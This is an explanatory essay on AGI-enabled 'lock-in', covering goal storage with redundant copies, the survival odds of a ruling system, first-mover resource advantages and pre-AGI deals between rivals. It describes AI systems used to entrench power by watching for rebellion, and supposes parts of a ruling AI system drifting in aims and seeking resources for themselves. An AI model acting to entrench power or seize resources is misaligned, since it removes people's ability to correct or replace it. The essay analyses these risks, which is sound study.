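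The idea that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years had little support when it first became popular. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* describes the blog's own earlier argument for it as "pretty hand-wavy". At that point the author could cite only some informal notes by Riedel. Riedel later co-wrote a longer study with Finnveden and Shulman, *AGI and lock-in*, which argues that AGI could make extreme kinds of lock-in technically possible. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) also takes seriously the possibility that events this century will have lasting effects on how good the future is.

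Assadi, drawing on Finnveden and colleagues, explains how AI could remove several of the usual causes of change. Rulers die, and their successors want different things, but AI systems need not age. People misread old books, but an AI system that understood the founders' aims could keep applying them to new situations. If its aims changed, someone could restore an earlier copy.

Lock-in depends more on stable judgement than on reliable storage, because even an exact copy of a goal doesn't settle how to apply it to things that whoever wrote it never imagined. Storing the goal reliably would be fairly easy. Suppose each stored bit has a one in a thousand chance of becoming corrupted between checks. If the system keeps three independent copies and goes with the majority, the chance of a bit being wrong falls to about three in a million. With five copies, it is about one in 100 million.

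A ruling system also has to survive. If it had a one in a thousand chance of collapsing each century, it would have less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting a million years. For an even chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about 7 in 100,000 per century. No human government has been anywhere near this reliable. AI systems might be, since they could store backups in many places and watch for rebellion without getting tired. But this is hard to test in advance, because an institution that survives for a thousand years could still easily have far too high a risk of collapse.

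Competition could return if different parts of the ruling system acquired slightly different aims and sought resources for themselves, or if colonists got too far away to control. Bostrom suggests that minds could make safety pacts, in which a trusted copy can undo any change that the original would have disapproved of. This could slow the drift in aims, but only if the copies stayed faithful themselves.

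Lock-in is much less likely if power stays divided. An early leader could fix its own values perfectly and still lose ground to faster-growing rivals, unless it had one of Assadi's three safeguards. Winning the first race to powerful AI is therefore enough for lock-in only if the winner can also stop anyone from catching up.

Even a temporary lead could have lasting effects, because the selection equation multiplies the effect of growth by the resources each side starts with. Suppose the first power to develop AGI gains 99 per cent of all resources, and its rivals then grow one percentage point a year faster. They would take about 460 years to catch up, or about 4,600 years if they grew only a tenth of a point faster. If all the resources within reach are claimed before then, and defence is easy, the first power could keep most of them indefinitely. Early control therefore matters more if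 competition ends soon than if it continues for millions of years.

Rivals who don't know which of them will win have a reason to make a deal early. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (summarised in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*) argues that agreements made before anyone knows who will win tend to reflect mutual benefit more than bargaining power. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of gaining all the world's resources, and each would benefit much less from the second half than from the first. Both would prefer a guaranteed half to the gamble, but once one of them has won, it has no selfish reason to share.

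Such a deal would face Fearon's commitment problem in its most severe form, since the winner might be strong enough to ignore the deal. One reader of the summary suggested that the United States and China could instead agree to build a joint AI system. If neither country could use it without the other, there might be no winner who could break a deal. But each would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the system or secretly built a second one.

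An early deal could also lock in a mistake, because the parties know less now than they will later. The paper suggests including ways to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived at the time. A winner could try to use such a clause to escape a fair agreement, so someone independent would have to decide whether it applied and have enough power to make the winner accept the decision.
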